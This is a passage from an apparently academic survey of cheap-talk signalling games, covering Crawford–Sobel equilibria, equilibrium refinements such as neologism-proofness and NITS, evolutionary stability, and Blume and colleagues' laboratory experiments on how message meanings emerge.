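The engineer has no reason to cheat. At the first boundary she wants 0.183, which is 0.117 from both 0.067 and 0.3. At the second she wants 0.517, which is 0.217 from both 0.3 and 0.733. If the bridge needs 0.5, she wants 0.55, and the highest message gets her 0.733, which is closer to that than the 0.3 she would get from the middle one.

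We can compare the equilibria by the minister's average squared error. The squared error averages L²/12 within an interval of length L, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the overall average is the sum of L³/12 over the intervals. With three intervals it is (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or about 0.016.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Amounts spent | Minister's expected loss | Engineer's expected loss |
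|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The square root of each loss gives the typical error, which is 29% of the full budget with no communication, 15% with two intervals and 13% with three. Nearly all the benefit comes from distinguishing "a little" from "a lot". The third interval adds little partly because the bias makes the intervals unequal. Three equal intervals would give a loss of 0.009.

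When the minister sets the budget, the engineer's loss is b², or 0.0025, more than his. If she could bind herself to tell the truth, he would lose nothing and she would lose only 0.0025, compared with 0.016 and 0.018 in the best equilibrium. But she can't, because once she knows the state she is better off exaggerating. With a bias this small, the minister would also do better to let her set the budget herself. She would overspend by 0.05 every time, and he would lose 0.0025 instead of 0.016. Crawford and Sobel's game doesn't allow him to hand over the decision, and a real minister might be unable to do it either.

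### More intervals and closer interests

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both players expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. With squared losses, the minister's errors average out to zero, so the engineer's expected loss equals the minister's plus a constant, and both players rank the equilibria the same way.

The ranking holds only before the engineer has seen the state. Suppose she has inspected the bridge and knows that it needs 0.45. She would like the minister to spend 0.5, which is exactly what he spends if he ignores her. With three intervals, her best message gets her 0.3, so in that state she would prefer to have no agreed code.

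The main further assumption is called condition (M). Once the first boundary is set, indifference determines each later one in turn, and condition (M) requires that raising the first boundary raises all the others. With equally likely states and squared losses, boundary i is i·t₁ + 2i(i − 1)b, as Utgoff (2005) shows in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game*, and this rises with t₁. Only one choice of t₁ can then put the last boundary at 1, so there is only one equilibrium partition for each number of intervals. Without condition (M) there may be several. *Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication* shows that two different partitions can have the same number of intervals even when the receiver's initial beliefs are the same, so counting the intervals no longer settles which partition is better.

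Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, states that if condition (M) fails, there is still a largest possible number of intervals and at least one equilibrium for every smaller number. The limit depends on the sender's bias always being in the same direction. If the engineer wanted to spend more than the minister on the worst bridges and less on the best, there would be equilibria with any number of intervals. The argument for a limit relied on a minimum gap between their preferred amounts, but this engineer and the minister must prefer exactly the same amount in some state in the middle.

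Crawford and Sobel's second result concerns different degrees of bias. If the players always settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver's expected payoff rises as the sender's preferences come closer to his own. These are the figures for equally likely states and squared losses:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.083 |
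| 1/5 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 1/50 | 5 | 0.0065 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 |

As the bias b falls from 1/5 to 1/10, the number of intervals stays at two, but the loss roughly halves because the boundary moves from 0.1 to 0.3, closer to the middle. When b is small, the loss is about b/3.

Economists often shorten this to the claim that closer interests mean better communication, leaving out the condition that players settle on the most informative equilibrium. The condition matters because babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero, so a pair with nearly identical interests may communicate nothing while a pair with a larger difference uses two messages. Later theorists looked for reasons players would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and experimenters tested whether people with different interests reveal as much as the model predicts.

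### When there is more to talk about

The limits are tight partly because the players discuss only one number, once, and the minister has no other adviser. In one of Wolitzky's examples, taken from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer would learn nothing from her praise of a single good. But she has no reason to lie about which of the two is better, since she does not care which one he buys. If the value of each good to the buyer, and the value to him of buying nothing, are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, her report raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, Utgoff's professor, who writes letters for two students, can rank them credibly even if she cannot be trusted to grade them.

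A second adviser also helps. If two engineers both know the state, the minister can spend what they report when they agree and, when they differ, choose an extreme amount that both would hate. As long as their biases are small compared with the range of possible spending, neither gains by lying alone, so both tell the truth.

Repeated meetings also change what people can reveal. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a sender and receiver who face a new problem each time and can see afterwards whether the sender was honest. The receiver could trust the sender until he catches her lying, then never listen to her again. If both care enough about the future, that threat can keep her perfectly honest even though he always acts purely for himself. Kivinen and Kuzmics object that neither player would want to carry out the threat, because ignoring her hurts them both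 and they would soon agree to start again. If the players can renegotiate like this, they can still reach an efficient arrangement, but the receiver has to compromise. For instance, the engineer tells the truth and the minister spends somewhat more than he thinks right.

### Green and Stokey, and a repaired proof

Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey worked on the same problem independently and slightly earlier. They circulated *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission* as a discussion paper in March 1980, but the journal version did not appear until 2007 (Green and Stokey 1980, 2007). Their game has finitely many states, messages and actions. The sender may have only imperfect information about the state, and the two players may begin with different beliefs about how likely each state is. Green and Stokey also studied how better information affects each player's welfare.

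The finite game has equilibria that Crawford and Sobel's lacks. Utgoff reproduces an example with two equally likely states and two actions. In the first state, the receiver wants the first action and the sender doesn't care. In the second, both want the second action, but being right is worth only half as much to the receiver as in the first. Full honesty and babbling are both equilibria. In other equilibria, the sender sometimes sends the second state's message when the first state occurs. She loses nothing by this, and the receiver still does best to follow her message as long as she does it no more than half the time. If she does it exactly half the time, he is indifferent between the two actions after that message and may choose at random.

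Green and Stokey set these equilibria aside as too fragile, because a small change in the payoffs can destroy them. If the sender even slightly preferred the first action in the first state, she would always send the message that leads to it in that state. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender is indifferent only at the boundaries, and the chance that the state falls exactly on a boundary is zero.

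Crawford and Sobel's theorem about their equilibria has needed one repair. Theorem 1 states in part that if the largest possible number of intervals is, say, five, there are also equilibria with four, three, two and one. In their original argument, which Utgoff follows, one chooses a first boundary, lets indifference generate the others, and counts how many intervals fit below 1. They argued that as the first boundary moves, this count never jumps by more than one, so it passes through every whole number on the way.

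Wolitzky places the error in this part of the proof, where an equilibrium with a given number of intervals is supposed to guarantee another with one fewer. Haruki Kono and Michihiro Kandori circulated a correction in 2019. The published version, *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021), gives a counterexample to the faulty statements and a correct proof of the theorem, which was right. The engineer's case does not depend on the disputed step, because any bias b that satisfies 2n(n − 1)b < 1 for some number of intervals n also satisfies it for every smaller number.

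### How much can be said, and in what words

If b is zero, the engineer and the minister have a common-interest game like Lewis's, but with a continuum of states. The formula then allows any number of equal intervals, and full revelation is also possible. A positive bias limits how fine a code they can sustain, which can make advice sound vague even when speaking takes no effort. The pairs in the reference games shortened their descriptions because words took time. The engineer's words take no time or effort, and she has as many as she likes, yet with a bias of one twentieth she can use only three.

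The model does not explain how those three words get their meanings. Its messages, like the lanterns, have no meaning outside an equilibrium, and Sobel notes that this makes them different from the words of a natural language. If the engineer can only raise a red, a green or a blue flag, she and the minister have six equally good codes, as the sexton and Revere did with three signals. Crawford and Sobel's analysis determines where the intervals begin and end, but treats the six codes as the same outcome.

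The choice of flags is therefore a convention in Lewis's sense, but the boundaries are not, because three intervals and a bias of one twentieth fix them at 0.133 and 0.467. If the two players agreed on one third and two thirds instead, the engineer would break the agreement whenever the bridge needed slightly less than a third.

The model also leaves no room for lying in the ordinary sense. An engineer who writes "0.9" when the bridge needs 0.5 has not lied if both players know that "0.9" is one of the messages she uses for anything above 0.467. The minister is never fooled, because in equilibrium he already knows how she uses every message. The model does not explain how he could have learned this if the two had started with three flags and no common language, because its players already know each other's strategies.

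## Choosing among equilibria, 1985 to 1996

The engineer and the minister could reach an equilibrium with one, two or three intervals, and the rules of their game do not determine which. The sexton and Revere have the same problem, since the lanterns may convey nothing even when each man is responding as well as he can to the other. Between 1985 and 1996 economists worked on two remedies. One uses the fact that people usually share a language before they play. The other models a large population playing the game repeatedly, to find which habits last.

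### Different words and different outcomes

Permutation multiplicity is one of two ways Blume and colleagues identify in which a communication game can have many equilibria. The players swap the messages around, and each state still leads to the same action. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, a firm about to hire her. Both want her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. She can tell the truth, but she could equally well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or even "my ability is low" when it is high, as long as Rayco read her words that way. Farrell and Rabin add that Greek can confuse American visitors in a similar way, because "yes" is "ne" and "no" sounds like "okeh".

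In outcome multiplicity, the equilibria lead to different actions, as the engineer's three equilibria do. Sally's case also has a babbling equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores what she says and gives her the undemanding job, the better choice for Rayco when she is equally likely to have high or low ability.

Lewis's account of convention depends on the swapped codes. An economist who wants to predict how much the engineer will reveal can ignore them but still has to choose among the equilibrium outcomes.

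Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because its efficiency might make it stand out. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this argument compelling, because whenever there are several equilibrium outcomes, the sender in some state gets exactly what she wants from babbling, as the engineer does when the bridge needs 0.45.

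### Why the standard refinements fail

In game theory, a refinement is an extra condition that rules out implausible equilibria. The best-known refinements concern what the receiver should believe after a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium. Under the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987), as Sobel defines it, the receiver may not attribute such a signal to a type who could never gain by sending it. Suppose that no job applicant takes a degree, because employers would pay graduates no more than anyone else. If, for less able people, a degree costs more than any employer would pay for it, an employer who meets a graduate must conclude that the graduate is able. Able people then have a reason to take degrees, so the criterion rules out the equilibrium in which nobody does.

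This argument needs a signal that nobody sends, and a cheap-talk game need not have one. Lai and Lim (2018) explain why in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*. Any equilibrium with unused messages can be changed so that, whenever the sender would have sent one particular message, she chooses at random between it and all the unused ones. The receiver learns the same thing from each of these messages and responds in the same way, so the sender doesn't mind which she sends. The outcome is the same, but no message is now unexpected, so a rule about unexpected messages does not apply. If the messages cost different amounts of money, the sender would choose the cheapest and the construction would fail.

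Another family of refinements keeps only the equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players, but these also fail to rule out equilibria without communication. Blume and colleagues point out that Lewis's game has an equilibrium in which both men play every one of their strategies with some probability and Revere learns nothing from the sexton. Because every strategy is already in use, mistakes introduce nothing new, and the equilibrium passes even strategic stability, one of the most demanding tests.

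### Farrell's new words

Joseph Farrell tried to choose among equilibria by assuming that the players share an ordinary language. He proposed the idea in a 1985 working paper, *Credible neologisms in games of communication*, and published it in 1993 as *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. If Sally says "my ability is high", Rayco understands her even if no one has used those words in this game before, though it may not believe her. Economists call this the rich-language assumption.

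Farrell calls an unused message with a clear literal meaning a neologism. He assumes that for every equilibrium and every set K of the sender's types there is an unused message that means "my type is in K". Lai and Lim state his two conditions for the receiver to believe it:

1. Every type in K would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the receiver believed the message.
2. No type outside K would do better.

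If both hold, only senders for whom the message is true have a reason to use it. Farrell calls such a message a credible neologism. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists against it.

The test works well in a game that Blume and colleagues describe, which we can set in Boston. The troops are equally likely to come by land or by sea, and this time the sexton can call down to Revere in English. Revere can warn of a land attack, warn of a sea attack, or raise a general alarm, which is a safe but second-best choice. The sexton's payoff comes first in each pair:

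| Troops come | Warn of land | Warn of sea | General alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| by land | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| by sea | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the pooling equilibrium, Revere ignores the sexton and raises the general alarm, because it is worth 2 to him and either specific warning is worth 1.5 on average. Suppose the sexton shouts "They are coming by land!" If Revere believes him, the sexton gets 3 instead of 2 when the message is true, and 0 instead of 2 when it is false. The message is therefore credible, and the pooling equilibrium fails the test. The separating equilibrium passes because the sexton already gets 3 in both states, and no new message could improve on that.

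Neologism-proofness can rule out the more informative equilibrium. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one of them or make her a manager and let her choose. Her payoff is 3 as a manager and 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task, but it requires Rayco to interpret everything she could say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. If Rayco took that sentence literally, it would consider the two tasks equally likely to be right and would do best to make her a manager. Sally prefers this whichever task is right, so the sentence is credible and the revealing equilibrium is not neologism-proof. The babbling equilibrium is, and it seems the sensible prediction here.

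### A game with no survivors

Farrell's test runs into trouble when one type of sender wants to pass for another. Blume and colleagues call their example Mimic. Let the sender be a job candidate, who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the receiver an employer with three posts to offer:

| Candidate | Specialist post | Trainee post | General post |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
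| weak | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Candidates cannot reveal in equilibrium whether they are strong or weak. If they did, the weak ones would get the trainee post and a payoff of −1, so they would do better to claim to be strong and get 1. In the only equilibrium outcome, the employer gives everyone the general post, where each gets 2. But if the employer believed a candidate who said "I am strong", a strong candidate would get 3 by saying it and a weak one would get 1. Only strong candidates would gain from the message, so it is credible. The test therefore rejects the only equilibrium outcome, so no equilibrium outcome passes.

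Farrell's test goes wrong because it compares a new message with the old equilibrium, as if the receiver would learn something from those who use the message and nothing from those who don't. Weak candidates have no reason to lie while silence still earns them the general post. But once strong candidates regularly say that they are strong, the employer will infer that the silent ones are weak and offer them the trainee post. Weak candidates will then say that they are strong too, and the employer will go back to giving everyone the general post.

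The same thing happens to the engineer. In the equilibrium with three intervals, the most the minister ever spends is 0.733. Suppose the engineer tells him, in words she has never used before, that the bridge needs at least 0.756. If he believes her, he will spend 0.878, the middle of the range from 0.756 to 1. An engineer whose bridge needs exactly 0.756 wants 0.806, halfway between 0.733 and 0.878, so she is indifferent between the two amounts. Engineers whose bridges need more prefer 0.878, and those whose bridges need less prefer 0.733, so the claim is credible and the equilibrium fails. But if the minister got used to the claim, he would conclude that an engineer who sends only the old top message has a bridge that needs between 0.467 and 0.756. He would then spend only 0.611 on her bridge, and engineers whose bridges need as little as 0.694 would start to make the new claim as well.

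Claims of this kind are hard to rule out because the engineer at the very top always wants more than the minister's highest amount. According to Blume and colleagues, neologism-proofness rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford–Sobel game whenever any of them is informative, which is a serious defect in a criterion meant to choose among them.

### The engineer with a sound bridge

Chen and colleagues proposed a milder condition in 2008, called "no incentive to separate" (NITS). It concerns only the lowest type of sender. An equilibrium passes if she does at least as well in it as she would if the receiver knew her type.

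Suppose the bridge needs no spending. With a bias of 0.05, the engineer wants the minister to spend 0.05. If he knew the truth, he would spend nothing, which is 0.05 less than she wants. If he ignores her, he spends 0.5, which is 0.45 more than she wants. With two intervals he spends 0.2, which is 0.15 too much, and with three he spends 0.067, which is 0.017 too much. She would therefore like to reveal the truth in the first two equilibria but not in the third, so only the equilibrium with three intervals passes.

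The same result holds for other numbers. If the first interval has length x, the minister spends x/2 on the soundest bridges. The engineer with the soundest bridge would rather have the minister know the truth if x/2 is more than 2b, or x is more than 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one before, so an equilibrium with one more interval exists exactly when the first interval is longer than 4b. Chen and colleagues prove for the general model that whenever an equilibrium fails NITS, there is another with one more interval. The equilibrium with the most intervals therefore always passes, and under condition (M) it is the only one that does.

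They also show that every equilibrium that fails NITS fails Farrell's test, because the engineers with the soundest bridges have a credible neologism against it. In effect, NITS applies Farrell's test only to neologisms from the bottom of the scale. This makes sense when the sender is biased upwards, since nobody with a worse bridge wants to pass it off as sound. If the engineer could prove, perhaps with photographs, that a bridge needs no more than a certain amount, the equilibria that fail NITS would disappear and no new ones would arise. If she could instead prove that it needs at least a certain amount, the engineer with the worst bridge would do so, then the one with the next worst, and so on until every state was revealed.

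Chen and colleagues give two further justifications, both of which depart slightly from cheap talk. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever he hears. In the other, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As the chances or the loss from lying shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy NITS, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. This is a substantial assumption about how people use words. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, make it explicit by requiring both players to treat higher messages as indicating higher states. They then repeatedly delete strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Under a condition like (M), the equilibrium with the most intervals is again the one left.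 In that equilibrium, the engineer exaggerates by using only the highest messages available to her.

### Rationality without equilibrium

Matthew Rabin kept Farrell's shared language but dropped the requirement of equilibrium. His condition in *Communication between rational agents* (1990), Credible Message Rationalizability, combines a rich language with the assumption that the players are rational. Blume (1996), in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, describes Rabin's theory as being about people who play once and can rely only on their common knowledge that both are rational.

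Rabin's theory suits strangers better than equilibrium does, since strangers have had no chance to learn each other's strategies. It guarantees communication in some games, but its predictions are weak where interests differ. Chen and colleagues note that in Crawford and Sobel's main example, Rabin's condition eliminates none of the equilibria, while Farrell's eliminates all of them whenever there are several.

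### Letting habits compete

The evolutionary approach to choosing among equilibria does not require players to have a language already. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and play the same game many times. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group that uses a different one does worse than the rest.

Suppose everyone in this population is sometimes a sexton and sometimes a rider, and they play the simplest lantern game, with two equally likely states, two signals and a payoff of 1 for the right warning. At first they all pool, which means that sextons always hang one lantern and riders always warn of a land attack. They succeed half the time. Then a tenth of them adopt a code in which one lantern means land and two mean sea. They still succeed half the time with the majority, but they always succeed with each other. Their average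 payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, against 0.5 for the majority, so their numbers should grow, and pooling is therefore not evolutionarily stable. The code is evolutionarily stable, because once everyone uses it, anyone who departs from it does worse.

In 1993 the economist Karl Wärneryd studied a class of games in which players' interests coincide perfectly and players do not know which role they will have. According to his abstract, only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable in these games. Blume and colleagues summarize the result as showing that only efficient equilibria survive in simple common-interest games.

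The definition is too strict for games with spare messages. If the sextons had a third signal that they never used, people could differ in how they would read it without anyone doing worse, so no single strategy would meet the definition. Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary Stability in Games of Communication*, therefore applied the idea to sets of strategies. They also let players keep the same role throughout, so senders and receivers formed separate populations.

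In their approach the spare messages become useful. Suppose that sextons and riders are now different people, that riders can raise the general alarm for a payoff of 2, and that the town has settled on pooling, with every sexton hanging one lantern and every rider raising the general alarm. Nobody ever sees two lanterns, so riders can change how they would respond to them without affecting anyone's payoff. Over time, some may come to think that they would warn of a land attack. This kind of payoff-neutral change is called drift.

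Now a sexton who sees the troops leave by land can gain by hanging two lanterns, because he gets 3 when the rider has drifted and still gets 2 otherwise. As more sextons do this, one lantern becomes stronger evidence of a sea attack. Once more than half of them signal a land attack with two lanterns, a rider who sees one lantern can be more than two-thirds sure that the troops are coming by sea, and he does better to say so. The town now has a signalling system, without anyone accepting a lower payoff or making an agreement.

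Pooling is vulnerable even when the sextons hang one or two lanterns at random and so use both signals. The riders respond to both signals in the same way, so the sextons have no reason to prefer either, and their habits can drift until one falls out of use. The standard refinements can't rule out this random equilibrium, but drift can lead the sextons away from it.

Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, study drift in a game without private information. Two players send each other messages and then choose between two actions. They get 2 each if both choose the good action, 1 each if both choose the bad one, and nothing if they differ. Without messages, a population playing the bad action cannot leave it, because anyone who switches alone gets nothing. With at least two messages, an unused one can come to serve as an invitation to play the good action,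 and the population eventually settles on that action permanently. The proof requires that people keep changing strategies even when everyone is doing equally well, and that nobody adopts a strategy that does worse than their current one.

### Where interests differ

Blume, Kim and Sobel prove that stable outcomes exist and are efficient in common-interest games. When interests only partly agree and each message has a small cost, the outcome that the sender prefers is stable. For games of partial common interest, in which the sender wants to reveal at least some of what she knows, they use a weaker notion of stability and prove that no stable set contains the outcome without communication.

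Blume later got a similar result by assuming more about the players. In his model, a population abandons an equilibrium only for another that nobody loses by trying. He thinks that people can recognize an equilibrium and rally to it, so it becomes a focal point through play. His sets of stable equilibria exist in every finite game, but his proofs need many spare messages. For two states and three actions, as in the game with the general alarm, he assumes more than 34.

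Evolutionary arguments become less useful for selecting an equilibrium as the players' interests diverge. Kim and Sobel find that, in games without common interests, a population keeps returning to every efficient payoff, so the theory hardly narrows the possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues likewise think that such arguments can do little to select among Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, because senders in different states want different things.

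### What the two remedies assume

Farrell's argument can apply to two people who meet once, since the sexton needs only to shout a sentence that Revere understands and has no reason to doubt. It cannot answer Lewis's question, though, because the sentence already has a meaning. The evolutionary argument begins with lanterns that mean nothing and ends with a code, so it meets Quine's objection. But it assumes a population whose members keep meeting and experimenting, and the proofs put no limit on how long the drift may take.

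In the evolutionary account, "two for land" and "two for sea" are equally stable, and early accidents decide between them. Farrell's test does not settle the choice either, even though it assumes a shared language, because it uses literal meanings only for messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. If the sexton always shouted "land" for the sea and "sea" for the land, and Revere read him correctly, the arrangement would be neologism-proof. Blume proposed another refinement in 1993 that does select the literal use, and *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) also builds a shared language into the model to predict which words people will use.

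## Blume's experiment with meaningless messages, 1994 to 1998

In evolutionary theory, a population that keeps playing Lewis's game should develop a working code, but the theory puts no limit on how long this takes. Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle had volunteers play the game for money. They circulated the results in November 1994 as a discussion paper, *Evolution of the meaning of messages in sender-receiver games* (1994), and published them in the American Economic Review as *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998). Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, knew of only one other experiment in which people had to signal private information without a common language, which Blume, Kim and Sprinkle had also run.

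### Twelve players and two letters

Each group had 12 players. The experimenters randomly assigned six as senders and six as receivers, and everyone kept the same role for all 20 periods of the game. Each period, the experimenters formed new random pairs of one sender and one receiver.

Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998), in *Learning in Sender-Receiver Games*, describe what happened in a period. Each sender learned his state, which was equally likely to be state 1 or state 2 and did not depend on the other senders' states. He sent one of two messages to his partner, who saw only the message and chose an action. Both then learned the state, the message, the action and what they had earned. At first the messages were the letters A and B, and the payoffs were these, with the sender's first in each pair:

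| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0, 0 | 700, 700 |
| State 2 | 700, 700 | 0, 0 |

A payoff of 700 meant a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Over 20 periods, the two players in a pair would each earn an average of $14 if they always succeeded and $7 if they only guessed.

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had devised this way of paying people in lottery chances. As Crawford explains, under standard assumptions it leads players to maximize their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. The method makes no difference in the basic game, because cautious and reckless players both want to be right as often as they can. It matters when the receiver has a safe option, as in one of the later versions, because a cautious player paid directly in money might choose a sure sum over a gamble that pays more on average.

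After each period, every player also saw a record of the states that had occurred and the messages all six senders had sent in them, for that period and all earlier ones. Economists call this record a population history. By the last period it contained 114 earlier messages. It did not include the receivers' choices, so a sender learned how receivers responded only from his own matches.

A receiver could use the record to infer what a message probably meant. Suppose that after three periods senders had been in each state nine times, and had sent A seven times in state 1 and three times in state 2. A receiver who saw A could estimate a 70% chance that the sender was in state 1, and would do best to choose action 2.

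Because players were paired at random, each met any given partner only three or four times. The pairs who sorted office photographs could use "PowerPoint" as a private name because they always worked together, but a private understanding would have earned players very little in Blume's experiment. To do much better than chance, they needed a code that most of the group used, which is closer to what Lewis meant by a convention.

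### Two readings of the letter A

In the payoff table, the successes are off the diagonal, since action 2 is right in state 1 and action 1 is right in state 2. If the numbers had matched, the players would have had an obvious code before the game began, because A is the first letter and would naturally go with state 1 and action 1.

With the numbers crossed, a sender can use the letters in two natural ways. He can name the state, sending A in state 1 and B in state 2. Or he can name the action he wants, sending B in state 1, where action 2 is right, and A in state 2. A receiver can likewise take a letter as the name of a state or of an action. The pair's success depends on whether they choose the same reading:

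| | Receiver thinks the letter names the state | Receiver thinks the letter names the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sender names the state | always right | always wrong |
| Sender names the action | always wrong | always right |

If the numbers had matched, all four combinations would have succeeded, and the experimenters would have learned only that people can count.

In their survey, Blume and colleagues say that the two associations conflict, which may make it hard for players to communicate at first. Each player may still have felt sure of one reading of the letters, but the group would have done no better than chance if the receivers were evenly divided. Even if nine in ten senders had named the state, half of their messages would have gone to receivers who took the letters to name actions.

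### From chance to a code

The experimenters ran this version with 15 groups. The table gives the share of pairs in which the receiver chose the right action:

| Period | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 48% | 65% | 74% | 88% | 95% |

In the first period the players did as well as people who ignore the messages. By period 20, the last, they nearly always succeeded, and all six pairs succeeded in 11 of the 15 groups. Luck cannot explain this, because a group without a code has one chance in 64 of getting all six pairs right. Among 15 such groups, we would usually expect none to do it. The remaining four or five failures among the 90 pairs came from the other four groups, about one in each.

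The result agrees with the evolutionary prediction. Most other theories do not predict it. Equilibrium theory also allows the players to ignore the messages forever, and Farrell's test and similar tests require a shared language, which would have to give these letters meanings the players did not have.

The figures in the middle of the table match no equilibrium, because with two equally likely states every equilibrium of this game gives a success rate of 50% or 100%. Blume and colleagues stress that, well before the groups had a convention, they did better than players without any communication. They think this intermediate stage may describe many real situations, such as a newly formed team or two people from different cultures, better than either extreme.

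Players can often succeed even when they don't all use the same code. If five of the six senders and five of the six receivers follow one code, and the remaining sender and receiver follow the reverse, a random pair succeeds when both follow the majority or neither does. The probability of this is (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72%, which is about the average in period 10. A code can therefore be useful before everyone has adopted it, but one player on each side using the reverse code is enough to make more than a quarter of the messages fail. If only four of the six on each side agreed, the success rate would be 56%, which players could hardly tell from chance in their own matches.

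An average over 15 groups could also rise smoothly if each group changed suddenly but at a different time. If half the groups had a perfect code in period 10 and the other half had none, the average would be 75%. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone whether each group changed gradually or suddenly. The truth is probably a mixture. In one group that played a later version of the game, the senders went from no pattern to complete agreement in about six periods, which is gradual but faster than the average.

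Blume and colleagues point out that the players could have established a code almost at once by following a simple rule. In state 1, senders would send the message used most often in state 1 so far, and in state 2 they would send the other. Everybody could see the record, so receivers could work out the same code. If senders chose at random in period 1, about three groups in four would have had a most common message for state 1 and could have communicated perfectly from period 2. If the rest chose at random once more, 95% of all groups could have done so by period 3. The actual average success rate in period 5 was only 65%.

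One reason may be that players have to share the rule itself. Suppose that in period 1 there are three senders in each state, and each group sends A, A and B. A player who applies the rule starting from state 1 assigns A to state 1, while a player who starts from state 2 assigns A to state 2, so they end up with opposite codes. Lewis had noticed this ambiguity of precedent, and the record on the screen did not remove it. Blume and colleagues conclude that new teams could benefit from instruction in how to use precedents to arrive at a code.

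Whether the successful groups had a convention in Lewis's full sense depends partly on what the players expected of each other. The experimenters recorded choices but did not ask about expectations. Since a wrong guess earned nothing, though, a receiver who acted on a letter presumably expected senders to use it in a certain way. Lewis's definition also requires that an alternative be available, and the reversed code was one.

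### Private symbols

Crossing the numbers removes one shared association, but there may be others that the experimenters did not think of. Players might feel, for instance, that the letter on the left of the screen belongs to the first state, or that A suits the better outcome. So after the 20 periods with letters, the same groups played a second session with messages that could not carry any shared association.

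The device is now usually called scrambled labels. Every player saw two symbols, an asterisk and a hash sign, in an order that varied between players. The computer translated each player's symbols into two underlying messages that nobody saw, and the translation differed between players. For example, if an asterisk stood for underlying message A on a sender's screen and for B on her receiver's, he saw a hash sign when she sent an asterisk.

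Each player's translation stayed the same for the whole session, so players could still learn what the symbols on their own screens meant. But they could no longer gain from a shared hunch. Suppose all the senders felt that an asterisk suited state 1. If everyone had seen the same symbols, that feeling would have produced a code in the first period. With private translations, the asterisk stood for A for some senders and B for others, so the receivers could not use the feeling even if they shared it. Blume and colleagues designed the translations to remove every focal point that players could have used to coordinate in advance.

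Lewis's account of salience could not handle this case. Three groups played the basic game in this form. At first they did not communicate, but they gradually improved, and in period 20 every pair chose the right action.

The paper on learning describes one of these groups in more detail. In the first period, half of the senders in state 1 and half of those in state 2 sent underlying message B, so the message carried no information. By period 7, all senders in state 1 were sending B and all senders in state 2 were sending A. The other two groups followed a similar pattern.

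Three groups is a small sample, but the direction of the result is hard to doubt. Without a code, all 18 pairs would succeed in the same period about once in 260,000 times. The players found a code even though private symbols gave them no ready-made reading to start from. This removes a possible objection to the session with letters, that players only had to notice which of two such readings was more popular.

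### Changing the game

The simplest game led so reliably to a code that the experimenters designed versions they expected to be harder. After the same first session with letters, other groups played these versions instead of the simplest game, again with private symbols and three groups per treatment.

In one version, the receiver had a third, safe action that gave both players a middling payoff in either state, like the general alarm in the Boston example. A receiver then needs some confidence in a message before acting on it, and until receivers act on messages, senders have little reason to use them consistently. But according to Blume and colleagues, the safe action did not affect the tendency towards a full code. Senders in all three groups sorted their messages by state, much as in the basic game.

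Blume and colleagues also tried an additional message. In theory, a spare message can help a population drift towards a code, but it could also make coordination harder, because three messages allow six signalling systems instead of two. They mention this treatment in their later survey but do not report its outcome there, so the survey gives no evidence on which effect is stronger.

The next change made senders prefer the safe action to the action that fitted their state. A signalling system was still an equilibrium, as it was when Sally wanted to be a manager, because receivers may read every message as naming one state or the other. Suppose that the safe action gives both players 400, the right action gives the sender 200 and the receiver 700, and the wrong action gives both nothing. If receivers read the messages this way, a sender can only tell the truth and get 200 or lie and get nothing.

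The population history can lead senders into this position. Suppose that, by accident, 60% of the messages that receivers read as A have come from state 1. A receiver who sees A then expects 0.6 × 700, or 420, from the action that is right in state 1, which is more than the safe 400. So receivers begin to take that action when they see A. Senders in state 1 now gain by sending A as long as the other message would get them the wrong action, and this strengthens the accidental pattern. All senders would be better off if none had made A informative, but once receivers have noticed the pattern, each sender does better by following it.

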